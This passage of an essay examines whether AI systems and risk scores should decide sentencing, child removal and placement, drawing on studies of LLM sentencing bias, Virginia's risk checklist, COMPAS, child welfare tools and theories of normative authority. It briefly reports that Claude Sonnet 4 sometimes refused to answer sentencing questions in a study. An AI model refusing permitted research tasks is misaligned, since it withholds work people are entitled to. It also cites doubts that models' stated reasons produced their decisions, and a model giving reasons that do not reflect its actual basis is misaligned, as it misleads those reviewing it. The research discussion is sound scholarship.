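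Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's, and they discuss both the benefits and the drawbacks of this. Consistency is less of an achievement if a model reaches it by leaving out one of the values.

In a lecture in April 2026, Posner suggested that the models are formalistic because they learn from the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges print in their opinions, and have no access to the motives and pressures behind them. He also doubted that a model's stated reasons are what produced its decision. In close cases, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" (quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). Chang would object to deciding by coin flip, but Posner's remark doesn't depend on the judge committing to anything. He wants someone the losing side can argue with,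 and a judge who drifted into her decision could still be that person.

### Language models passing sentence

Sentencing leaves more room for values than choosing between two states' laws, and studies of AI sentencing disagree. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges', and all the models were closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves were. The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argue that models which meet this minimal standard are closer to any plausible one.

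But being close to the average judge is an advantage only if the average judge is about right, which Ryberg doubts. The three judges gave the burglar 18, 24 and 30 months. Their average is 24, and they differ from it by 6, 0 and 6 months, or 4 months on average. A machine that always gave 27 months would differ from it by only 3, and so would do better than the judges by this measure. But if the right sentence was 18 months, which one of the judges chose, the judges were wrong by 0, 6 and 12 months, an average of 6, and the machine was wrong by 9.

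*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study, had models pass sentence in real cases. Their sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had passed and were about as severe. Different models gave similar sentences, and so did repeated runs of the same model, which is the most direct evidence that a model is consistent with itself when sentencing. But since the models agree with the courts, they presumably also share whatever priorities and prejudices the courts have.

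A much larger test, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), gave much worse results. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed, one at a time, facts that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Using 161 values for these facts, they made 177,100 versions, then asked 16 models, mostly small or medium-sized, to pass sentence.

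On average, changing such a fact changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases. Some of these changes may be random, because a model can answer the same question differently even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove chance from its output. Hu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the changes ran in one direction. They made 96 comparisons for each model with a significance threshold of 10%, so chance alone would make about ten look significant. For 14 of the 15 models tested at a temperature of 0, they calculated that chance was very unlikely to produce as many significant results as they found.

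The bias was often in the same direction as earlier research had found in real courts. When a defendant's sex affected the sentence, women usually got shorter sentences, and when household registration affected it, people registered as living in the countryside usually got longer ones. The models whose sentences came closest to the real ones were also the most biased. Thomsen feared this result when he argued against training a program on past sentences.

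The models' sentences differed from the courts' by an average of almost 65 months and were generally much too harsh. Raising the models' temperature setting made their sentences vary more and the bias harder to detect, so a less consistent model may look fairer. Newer and larger models did no better, but the newest in the study date from 2025 and few of them were built to reason step by step. We therefore can't assume that today's leading models would make errors this large, or that they are free of the biases.

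Smaller tests suggest that progress in one respect may not carry over to another. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), a preliminary study, tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, on sentencing stories. The models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good impression of a person affects how everything else about them is judged, but more prone to see victims as especially virtuous. Results differed between models and between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer.

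Models look steadier in the related field of legal interpretation. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that their answers converged across model families, settings and prompt variations, and that people disagreed with one another much more than the models did. Sentencing may be different, because a model might answer consistently when a burglar plainly belongs in prison but change its answer with a clerk's phrasing when the case is evenly balanced.

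### Removing and placing children

The ten child welfare pilots the ACF is funding are meant to support caseworkers' decisions, so they will not show how well a machine would decide by itself whether to remove children or where to place them. A fair test of that would be harder to design than one for marking or sentencing.

Suppose investigators remove 40 of 1,000 children, and a machine working from the same files would also have removed 40, but only 20 children are on both lists. An agency can follow the 20 children whom only the machine would have removed and see how many came to harm at home. But it can't know what would have happened at home to the 20 whom only the investigators removed. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Researchers can get round part of it by looking at similar children whom a more lenient investigator left with their parents. But they have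 no such comparison for children whom every investigator would remove, and those are the cases where a machine's mistake could be fatal.

Agreement would be easier to measure. Researchers could give a model the same family description that Benbenishty and colleagues gave 828 practitioners, repeat the question in different words, and check whether its recommendation was stable and close to theirs. But the practitioners' recommendations were linked to their general attitudes to removal, so a model that matched the average practitioner would also reflect their average attitude. For the choice between the aunt and the foster family, a researcher could follow the girl for years in whichever home she went to and count her school moves and visits from relatives, but those counts would not show which of the two should have mattered more.

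## What happens when people decide with a machine's score

Courts and child welfare agencies mostly give a machine's score to a person, who then makes the decision. A judge who reads that a burglar is "high risk" has to decide how much to rely on that score when she chooses his sentence.

A person reviewing a machine's score can go wrong in two ways. Automation bias is a tendency to defer too much to a machine's output, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Selective override is departing from the score more often for some groups than for others, for example by ignoring high scores for white defendants and following them for Black defendants.

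Counting how often someone departs from the score tells us little about either problem. Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 20 wrong. A caseworker who reverses ten at random will, on average, correct two mistakes and make eight new ones, raising the total from 20 to 26. If her colleague also reverses ten but is right about nine, the total falls to 12. A third caseworker who reverses none may have checked every file carefully or not read any.

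### Virginia's judges

The most detailed evidence on sentencing comes from *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), which examines how judges in Virginia used risk scores. The state had abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission designed a checklist to identify those least likely to reoffend. Courts across the state began using the checklist in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud.

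The checklist predicts whether an offender will have a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for the offence, age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult adds nine. If the total is below a cutoff, the judge gets a cover sheet with a box ticked to recommend an alternative punishment, which she can refuse.

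Stevenson and Doleac first compared offenders just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups were very similar except for the ticked box, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff probably came from the recommendation. Offenders just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The box influenced judges, but they diverted only 44% of the offenders for whom the tool recommended diversion.

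To estimate the effect on the whole system, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for the tool with those who weren't, before and after its introduction. If $E$ is the average outcome for eligible offenders and $N$ the average for the others, then

$$\text{effect} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}}).$$

Subtracting the second change removes any trend that affected both groups. The tool's net effect on incarceration and sentence length was close to zero, although the state had introduced it to keep people out of prison. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher, which offset their leniency towards offenders who had one.

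There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell either. The main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point, and most of the alternative estimates were not statistically significant. By contrast, a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) had suggested that following an algorithm in bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. But a simulation like this assumes that a judge who releases a high-risk defendant has misjudged the risk, when she may have released him for another reason.

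In Virginia, the other reason often seems to have been youth. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and the same recommended sentence. The burglar's youth creates the same conflict between desert and public protection. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the judges were pursuing a goal that conflicts with sentencing by risk. They also built a second risk measure from court records and found no sign that it explained the judges' departures. This makes it less likely that the judges were better at spotting risk, although court records would not show a defendant's remorse, for example.

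Stevenson and Doleac then simulated what would have happened if every judge had followed the tool. Introducing it actually raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by about 12%. With full compliance, the figures would have been 15 points and roughly 50%. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that strict adherence would also have reduced incarceration overall. A system deciding alone would therefore have locked up fewer people but treated the young more harshly. By departing from the tool, judges prevented most of the harm to the young but gave up the reduction in incarceration, and they could not have learned from any prediction of reoffending whether that was worth it.

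A judge who spares a 20-year-old despite his score can explain why his age matters, but judges' freedom to depart from the score also allowed racial disparities that have no such justification. According to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), Black defendants received sentences roughly 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, even after allowing for the guidelines' recommendation, the judge and a second measure of risk. Across the state, there was no evidence that the tool widened the racial gap, since judges had already treated Black defendants more harshly without it. But in the courts that responded most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'.

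Judges also had good reason not to rely heavily on the score. Given one offender who reoffended and one who did not, the tool scored the first higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac's own model, which used much more information, reached only 59%. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics," and judges appeared to use the scores less as time went on.

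A separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, and only for those with high scores. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges suggested to Stevenson and Doleac that leniency toward a sex offender risks a public outcry if he reoffends, and that a low score gives the judge a second opinion to point to. If they are right, the score lets judges share the blame for decisions they still make themselves.

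Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defence could see the score while they negotiated. The score may therefore have influenced an agreed sentence before a judge reviewed it.

### What COMPAS predicts

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best-known commercial risk tool in American courts. Its general scale predicts whether someone will commit a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, and a separate scale covers violent offences. Each score runs from 1 to 10 and ranks the person against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

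If the burglar scores 8, the judge learns that he is riskier than most people in the comparison group, but not whether his next offence would be shoplifting or robbery, or whether prison would make it less likely. The score also doesn't cover what he deserves, whether his sentence would deter other burglars, or how to weigh any of this against his new job. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016), but judges would have to answer these questions themselves even if the scores were perfectly accurate.

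The score can also hide a value conflict that the judge would otherwise have noticed. Stevenson and Doleac cite research showing that tools with only two inputs can predict as well as COMPAS, which has access to 136. In one study, the inputs were age and number of previous convictions. Suppose the burglar would have scored 5 instead of 8 if he were forty. If the judge adds six months because of his score, some of that time is for his youth, and she may then take a month off for the same reason. If she knew how much his age had raised the score, she could deliberately decide whether it should lengthen or shorten his sentence. COMPAS's owner treats its formula as a trade secret, so neither she nor his lawyer can easily find out.

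### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive tool in child protection since August 2016. When someone reports a child at risk, a screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the family. The tool gives the screener a score only for reports of possible neglect, because state law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe how the tool works in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*.

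The tool uses county records about the children and adults named in the report, including their previous contact with child protection and other county services. It predicts whether a child would later be removed from home if the county investigated, and shows the screener a score from 1 to 20. For most families the screener gets only this score, but for the highest scores the default is to investigate. People often call this mandatory screening, although a supervisor can override it.

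Choosing to predict removal settles part of a value question before anyone sees a score. The first version of the model also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped this prediction because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department. Removal is a better sign of serious danger than another call about the child, but it also depends on how much danger caseworkers and courts think a child should have to tolerate.

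Let $H$ stand for serious harm at home and $R$ for removal. The chance of removal is

$$P(R) = P(H)\,P(R \mid H) + P(\text{not } H)\,P(R \mid \text{not } H).$$

Suppose that in two neighbourhoods, 10% of the reported children are in serious danger. In the first, past caseworkers removed 60% of those children and 2% of the rest. In the second, they removed 80% and 5%. A reported child's chance of removal is then 7.8% in the first neighbourhood and 12.5% in the second. If a model trained to predict removal can use the county's records to tell the neighbourhoods apart, it will give higher scores in the second, even though the children there are no more likely to be in danger. Its predictions of removal would be accurate, but a screener who trusted them as predictions of harm would repeat the earlier caseworkers' view of when to break up a family.

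Predicting harm directly would avoid this, but agencies rarely have reliable records of it. Scores based on removal still contain information about danger. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) found that children with higher scores on a similar tool in Colorado had more hospital visits of kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment. Caseworkers do not decide which children end up in hospital, so the tool cannot have been predicting only caseworkers' habits.

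For a time, a fault in the Allegheny tool showed screeners some incorrect scores, which allowed researchers to look for automation bias. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied these cases in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Screeners had brought their decisions closer to the scores after the tool arrived, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They could still check the score against the report and the family's records. They did not catch every error, but their lower agreement with incorrect scores is better evidence of real review than any overall rate of agreement.

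In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of screening decisions in Allegheny. They calculated that if the tool had decided alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases led to an investigation would have been 20%. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, screeners said that they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations. Here too, people departed from the score differently for different groups, but in this case it narrowed a racial gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without people. That is true, but we need the comparison to judge whether AI should decide alone.

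Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions people made using the tool with those made before it existed. Before the tool, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or nearly half. Together with the study by Cheng and his co-authors, this suggests that screeners and the tool together produced smaller racial gaps than either would have alone.

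The improvement was mostly among high-scoring families, for whom the default is to investigate, and screeners also became more alike in how they treated Black and white families. Some of the gain may therefore have come from limiting screeners' discretion. Rittenhouse and colleagues report fewer mistaken investigations and fewer missed cases among both Black and white children, but they judge mistakes by whether the child was later removed from home, which again treats past removal practice as the standard. Two of the three researchers lead a research programme on such tools, so an independent team should repeat the analysis.

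### Randomised trials

Grimon and Mills ran the strongest test so far, in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, covering about half of the 4,681 children in the trial, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of a child being removed from home within two years. Using the score was optional, but the teams' notes show that they looked at it at least 73% of the time when it was available.

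Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower. This effect is only just statistically significant ($p = 0.046$). In an earlier draft, from January 2025, Grimon and Mills put the reduction in injury admissions at 29%. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

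More surprisingly, the teams achieved this without simply investigating more of the children with high scores. The score summarised a family's history but contained nothing about the new allegation, which only the team had heard. Judging from their notes, the score prompted teams to discuss both the allegation, in light of that history, and what had changed since.

The workers may also have considered how much a visit would help, which a risk score does not measure. A child with a score of 20 had a 48% chance of removal within two years, and a child with a score of 15 had a 14% chance. But if a visit would do nothing for the first child and would get the second child's father into treatment, the team should visit the second.

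The law did not permit a third group in which the algorithm made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated how well the algorithm would have done alone. They found that people using the tool probably outperformed it on safety and fairness. Teams with the score also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, but fewer than 4% of the children in the trial were recorded as Black, so this finding needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

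In a newer trial, scores changed decisions in a different direction. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where investigation supervisors received the scores. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened. People who care most about safety will welcome these results, but they cannot show whether the extra placements were worth the loss of family ties.

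Oregon stopped using a child welfare algorithm in 2022 amid concerns about racial bias, but in 2026 use of such tools is growing. The Colorado county made its tool available for all reports when the trial ended, and the federal government is funding pilots in ten more places. The tools are still advisory, so their safety depends heavily on the people who read the scores.

### When review is more than nominal

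*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that require a person to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell which is which. He thinks the policies therefore do harm by legitimising tools that an agency could not otherwise defend. If an agency buys a flawed tool and a child is hurt, it can blame the caseworker who was supposed to catch the error. Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to show evidence that the tool is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

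The Virginia results support part of Green's case, since judges' discretion brought no detectable gain in public safety and led to worse treatment of Black defendants. But Allegheny's screeners caught some of the wrong scores, and Colorado's teams did better with a score than they probably would have by always following it. Green seems right to demand evidence, and the evidence so far suggests people can supervise a tool in some working conditions but not in others.

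One condition is having enough time to consider each case. The Colorado teams read out each allegation and discussed it until they all agreed on what to do. If an exam board had someone confirm 300 machine-marked answers an hour, that person would have twelve seconds for each, enough to notice a blank page but not to follow an original argument.

A reviewer needs information that the machine lacks. A Colorado team could overrule a low score because it had heard a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history. A judge who has only the record used to produce the score has much less reason to depart from it. She also needs to know what the score predicts and which facts raised it, or she may count the defendant's age twice, once through the score and again in her own judgment.

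People who decide with a machine's score have to be free to depart from it in practice as well as on paper. Virginia's judges could ignore a recommendation for leniency without giving reasons, because the ordinary sentence still complied with the guidelines. Diverting a young defendant with a high score was harder, since that fell outside the guidelines and required written reasons. From 2009, legislators deciding whether to reappoint a judge also formally considered how often she had followed the guidelines. In Allegheny, a supervisor who overrides the default and stops an investigation has more to explain if the child comes to harm than one who lets it go ahead. Asking for reasons is sensible, but requiring them only for departures makes it safer for decision-makers to follow the machine.

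Finally, reviewers need feedback. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, screeners did not find out what happened to the families they had or hadn't referred for investigation, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. An agency can tell screeners about those outcomes. It can also test for automation bias by putting wrong scores into practice files, much as exam boards hide pre-marked answers among an examiner's scripts. If workers depart from the wrong scores no more often than from the right ones, they are reviewing the scores in name only.

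Feedback can also show when a judge overrides scores more often for some groups than for others. A court could show a judge that she diverts 50% of low-scoring white defendants from prison but only 35% of low-scoring Black defendants, and ask her to explain the difference. It could also tell her that the young people she spared reoffended more often than older ones. But she may have expected that and still think it right to spare them, even though the legislature wanted the lowest-risk offenders kept out of prison.

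## Who is entitled to settle a value conflict

Virginia's legislature and its judges disagreed about how much a defendant's youth should count. One of them may have had the better view, but that would not determine whose view should prevail. Suppose a retired judge watches the court sentence the burglar and understands the case better than the presiding judge does. If she announced a sentence from the gallery, the burglar would not have to serve it, because she lacks normative authority, which is the standing to settle which value prevails in a decision that binds other people.

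A machine could be in her position. Even if it decided better than judges do, someone would still have to explain why its decisions should bind the burglar. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several grounds for such authority. Each has to be checked against current practice, because a ground that rules out machines may also rule out much of what judges, caseworkers and examiners do now.

### A mandate from voters

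Citizens disagree about whether punishment should mainly protect them or give offenders what they deserve, and nobody can prove one side right. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) call the result a justificatory gap. If we knew the correct ranking of the purposes of sentencing, the state could defend a sentence by showing that it followed from that ranking. Since we don't, defenders of democracy instead offer the political justification that the people bound by the ranking had a say in choosing it.

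Requiring a democratic mandate does not exclude machines, because a parliament can vote to have a program apply its sentencing rules. The stronger objection is that the mandate may not cover the choice between conflicting values. England's Parliament did not rank the purposes of sentencing, so voters have never endorsed putting public protection first in the burglar's case. Parliament did at least leave that choice to the judge. If it had only approved the budget for a sentencing program, it would not have authorized the software company to supply its own ranking.

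Some democrats also argue that majorities tend to be right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of picking the better option, the majority picks it about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figure is over 99.9%. Steingrüber and Baum reply that real voters are rarely independent, and that experts could use the theorem to defend a vote among themselves. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and there isn't one if the burglar's two possible sentences are on a par.

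### Someone to answer for the decision

If the agency takes the six-year-old girl away, her mother can demand that somebody explain why, listen to her objections and face consequences if the agency was careless. A machine cannot face consequences, but an official can answer for it, much as a minister answers for letters her department sends that she hasn't read. The official could defend the decision to use the machine and how people set it up. The mother might not accept this as an explanation of why the agency took *her* daughter, although a caseworker following a strict rule could tell her little more.

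Officials can also avoid answering for a decision by blaming a machine. After the British government abandoned its A-level formula in 2020, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The phrase obscured the fact that people had chosen the formula. But people can avoid answering for their own decisions too. Judges in England and the United States are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and an examiner marking anonymous scripts never meets the students she fails. The need for answerability is therefore a reason against any arrangement in which nobody has to defend the result, whether or not it involves a machine.

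Susienka argues that people are owed a decision-maker who bears the moral weight of the decision. When a court sends a man to prison for life, he deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will mean for him and who tells him so. She calls this "recognition respect", a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall.

If she is right, no machine that lacks this appreciation should pass sentence, however accurate it is. A judge who reads forty sentences off a chart in a morning also fails her standard, but we can ask more of judges too, so this is no reason to reject it. However, the burglar might reasonably prefer a fair sentence from a machine to a harsh one from a judge who fully appreciated how serious it was, so recognition respect cannot be all he is owed.

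### Reasons that the loser can contest

Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) presents an argument by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira. He thinks a court's authority to bind people depends on reasons that are specific to the case, that a human judge has written and can defend, and that the losing side can contest. He argues that statistical systems cannot supply such reasons because their outputs rest on correlations. In his view, a judge may use AI for support but may not let it replace her reasoning.

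This is a good objection to sentencing the burglar by a risk score, because he cannot answer the fact that many people with his record reoffend. It is a weaker objection to a program that applies a published rule, which his lawyer can check. Language models can also write reasons, although Posner doubts that the stated reasons produced their decisions.

Many respected human decisions would also fail De Oliveira's test. English and American juries convict people without giving reasons, and an examiner often awards 14 marks out of 20 without explanation. If the burglar can challenge the reasons before a human appeal court, it is also unclear why a person must have written them.

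### Judges who do not know what they ought to do

The usual case for human judges assumes that they can explain their decisions in a way machines can't. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) challenges this assumption. Cox says that people who demand an explanation want an "aligned" one, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that led to it. The burglar has good reason to want this. If the judge cites public protection but actually jailed him out of dislike for his clothes, a better-dressed man with the same record might go home.

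The judge Cox describes is honest and knows why he decided as he did, but he has *normative uncertainty*, meaning he is unsure what he ought to do even when he knows the facts. She does not claim, as critics of human judges often do, that judges hide their biases or do not understand their own minds.

In Cox's example, an empty self-driving car is speeding out of control towards a crowded junction. A bystander named Turner hacks into it and makes it swerve, and it hits a cyclist, Primo, who sues her. On one legal theory, Turner must pay because she used Primo's body merely as a means of saving others. On another, public necessity is a complete defence, so Primo gets nothing. The judge thinks each theory is 50% likely to be correct, and each implies that ruling the other way would be an obvious and serious mistake. Cox thinks it is rational for the judge to toss a coin, since the options look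 evenly balanced to him. The toss comes out in Turner's favour.

| Ruling | If the first theory is correct | If the second theory is correct |
|---|---|---|
| For Primo | Right | Obviously wrong |
| For Turner | Obviously wrong | Right |
| For Turner, because of a coin toss | Obviously wrong | Obviously wrong |

The judge should not mention the coin in his opinion. Both theories imply that the case has a clear answer, so a ruling that rests on a coin toss is wrong whichever theory is correct. He writes about public necessity instead, and Primo never learns what decided his case. Cox argues that opinions also often omit what decided the case when a judge leans towards one theory or uses a more sophisticated method than a coin. She concludes that the demand for aligned explanations, whatever its other merits, gives us no reason to prefer human judges.

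Her argument depends on the judge believing that the case has a right answer. A judge who thinks the burglar's two possible sentences are on a par can say so without defeating her own purpose. She can explain that the law allows both, that neither is better, and that she is putting rehabilitation first. So an honest explanation may be easier in a hard case like this than in one where the judge is merely unsure of the right answer, if judges are willing to tell a man that he could have received the other sentence.

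Reasons can be useful even when they don't match what decided the case. Primo can appeal against the judge's written reasons, and a higher court can decide whether they are legally sound without knowing about the coin. This preserves much of what De Oliveira wants, but it also strengthens the case for machines, because a court could review a machine's written reasons in the same way.

### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

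In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that the values that might support such a right actually do. Susienka cites him as an advocate of the right, but Huq rejects it as a general principle. He points out that people have already made many judgments by the time a machine is in use, so those who demand a human decision are asking for human judgment at one moment, after the machine has classified somebody. Since officials can also treat people like numbers, he thinks people have a better claim to a "well-calibrated" machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality.

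Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because a conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems to show why people need access to a human being. Huq answers that human review may help one applicant now, but correcting the system may do more good in the long run. That is true of errors that a programmer can find and fix, but correcting the system later would have done little for Taylor while she waited for somewhere to live.

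Huq also makes an exception for decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". Sentencing the burglar and choosing the girl's home both seem to qualify, so his article does not support automating them. But Cox doubts the exception will last, because it rested partly on what machines could not do in 2020, and language models can now produce passable moral arguments. Anyone who wants to keep the exception needs a reason that would hold even if machines were good at ethics.

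She suggests that a right to a "better" decision is worth little when nobody is sure which decision is better. Engineers usually handle this uncertainty by building in one set of objectives, and Cox identifies two mistakes that can follow.

Suppose they are 51% confident in a theory that allows either prison or a community order for the burglar, and 49% confident in one that allows only the community order. A machine that follows the first theory may send him to prison, even though both theories allow the community order.

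The other mistake is to ignore how much is at stake. Suppose the engineers are 90% confident in a theory that favours prison and treats a community order as a slight mistake. They give a 10% chance to a theory on which imprisoning him would be a grave injustice, 20 times as bad as the slight mistake. The expected harm of each sentence is then

$$\text{prison: } 0.1 \times 20 = 2, \qquad \text{community order: } 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9.$$

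The community order is the better choice, even though the theory that favours it is probably false. A machine that follows only the more plausible theory will choose prison.

A programmer could build this calculation into the machine, much as Thomsen proposes to average theories of punishment. But Cox warns that there may be no common scale for measuring mistakes under rival theories, and that some theories may have no scale at all. Someone had to invent the 20 in the example, and she says nobody has a general solution to this problem.

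Cox would therefore ask how much we should decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. Drivers do well to decide in advance not to swerve for squirrels, because they have no time to think when one runs out. A court has time, and part of its job is to consider hard cases, where a new fact may show that a principle everyone accepted was wrong. People who use a machine usually have to settle many cases together, whereas a judge can settle one. Cox offers no method for choosing the scope, but her reasoning favours deciding the burglar's case individually, and probably the girl's too.

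However, this argument is about how to decide well under uncertainty, and it does not show that the judge is entitled to decide. It could also change with the technology, because some researchers are designing systems that are uncertain about what people want and ask them before acting, which would narrow the scope of choice again.

Cox thinks judges might use machines as conversation partners to help with value questions. A judge could describe her reasons for imprisoning the burglar, and a language model could identify a conflict with a principle she relied on last month. The machine would need no authority of its own, because the judge would still make the decision. An American appeal judge, Joshua Deahl, has used ChatGPT to test his intuitions about what is common knowledge. The risks include flattery that makes a judge overconfident, the loss of her own skills, and leaks of confidential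 deliberations.

### Judges who could be defendants

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect arguments about machines' mistakes to weaken as the machines improve, so in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2018) they look for a reason to keep human judgment that would hold even if machines decided better than people. They propose role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. They suggest that the legal system will therefore be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. Human jurors already know that they could one day be on trial, so when they convict someone, they take part in self-rule.

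Unlike a mandate from voters, role-reversibility (the requirement that whoever judges could also be judged) excludes in principle any machine that nobody can put on trial. But the reversal is often only theoretical, since a well-paid judge, for example, is very unlikely to burgle a house. The requirement is very easy to meet if the law against burglary only has to apply to her, but it disqualifies most judges if they must run a real risk of being in the burglar's position.

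A supporter of machine sentencing could add that legislators are subject to the laws they pass, so a program that applied their sentencing rule would be applying the judgment of people who could themselves be defendants. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that a legislator votes on a category of offenders and never has to look at a particular defendant and think that she could have been in his place. This is a fair answer, but it also counts against mandatory sentences, which leave a judge nothing to decide however strongly she identifies with the defendant.

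In foster care, role-reversibility, the possibility that decision-makers could face the same kind of decision themselves, does more for the mother than for the six-year-old girl, because a caseworker could lose her own children to an agency but cannot become a child again. Nearly all examiners have sat exams, though few will have to sit another.

### Condemning an offender

In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment differs from a penalty because it expresses condemnation. He classed parking tickets and failing grades as penalties. An argument based on condemnation would therefore apply to sentencing but not to grading. It would not apply to foster care either, because an agency removes a child to protect her, not to punish her parents.

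A machine can print the words "the court condemns your conduct", but it does not itself disapprove of what a burglar did. This would exclude machines from sentencing in principle if condemnation had to come from whoever decided the sentence. But the condemnation arguably comes from the state. A judge who privately considers burglary trivial still condemns it on the state's behalf when she passes sentence, and she could do the same if a machine had calculated the sentence.

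A court uses the length of a sentence to tell an offender how serious his wrong was, so a judge who only reads out an AI's number seems not to have made that judgment herself. This gives her a reason to consider whether she can endorse the number. But the same objection applies to a judge who imposes a statutory minimum that she thinks is unjust. At most, condemnation requires a person to endorse the sentence. That would rule out an AI that sentences offenders on its own, but not one that recommends a sentence to a judge.

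### Duties to a child or a pupil

Susienka attaches duties to people's roles, and these duties seem especially strong in foster care because an agency that removes a child takes on much of a parent's responsibility for her. It would be strange for parents to let a program choose which relative their daughter should live with, and then tell her that they had no opinion.

But caring for the girl also means finding her a good home. If a program found better homes than caseworkers did, an agency that refused to use it would be putting its staff's role ahead of her welfare. Parents often delegate decisions to doctors and teachers without neglecting their children. They can't delegate the continuing responsibility of listening to the child, noticing when she is unhappy and changing the arrangement if it fails. Present machines cannot take on this responsibility, and a caseworker who has too many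 families and has met the girl once, for twenty minutes, is not fulfilling it well either.

A classroom teacher owes her pupils encouragement as well as accurate marks, and she would find it harder to encourage them if a machine did all her marking. An examiner on a state test owes an anonymous student little more than a careful and fair mark. A duty of care is therefore a much better reason to keep people involved in foster care decisions and classroom marking than in marking anonymous exams.

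### When a developer chooses the weights

Steingrüber and Baum argue that if an AI system coerces people, the real coercer is whoever set its constraints. They add that a system coerces people only if those people cannot easily go elsewhere. If your shopping assistant refuses to buy meat, you can use another one or go to the butcher. The burglar cannot choose a different court, and the girl's mother cannot choose a different agency. A company that sets the weights in a system used to decide their cases therefore exercises public power, even if its engineers think of the weights as technical settings.

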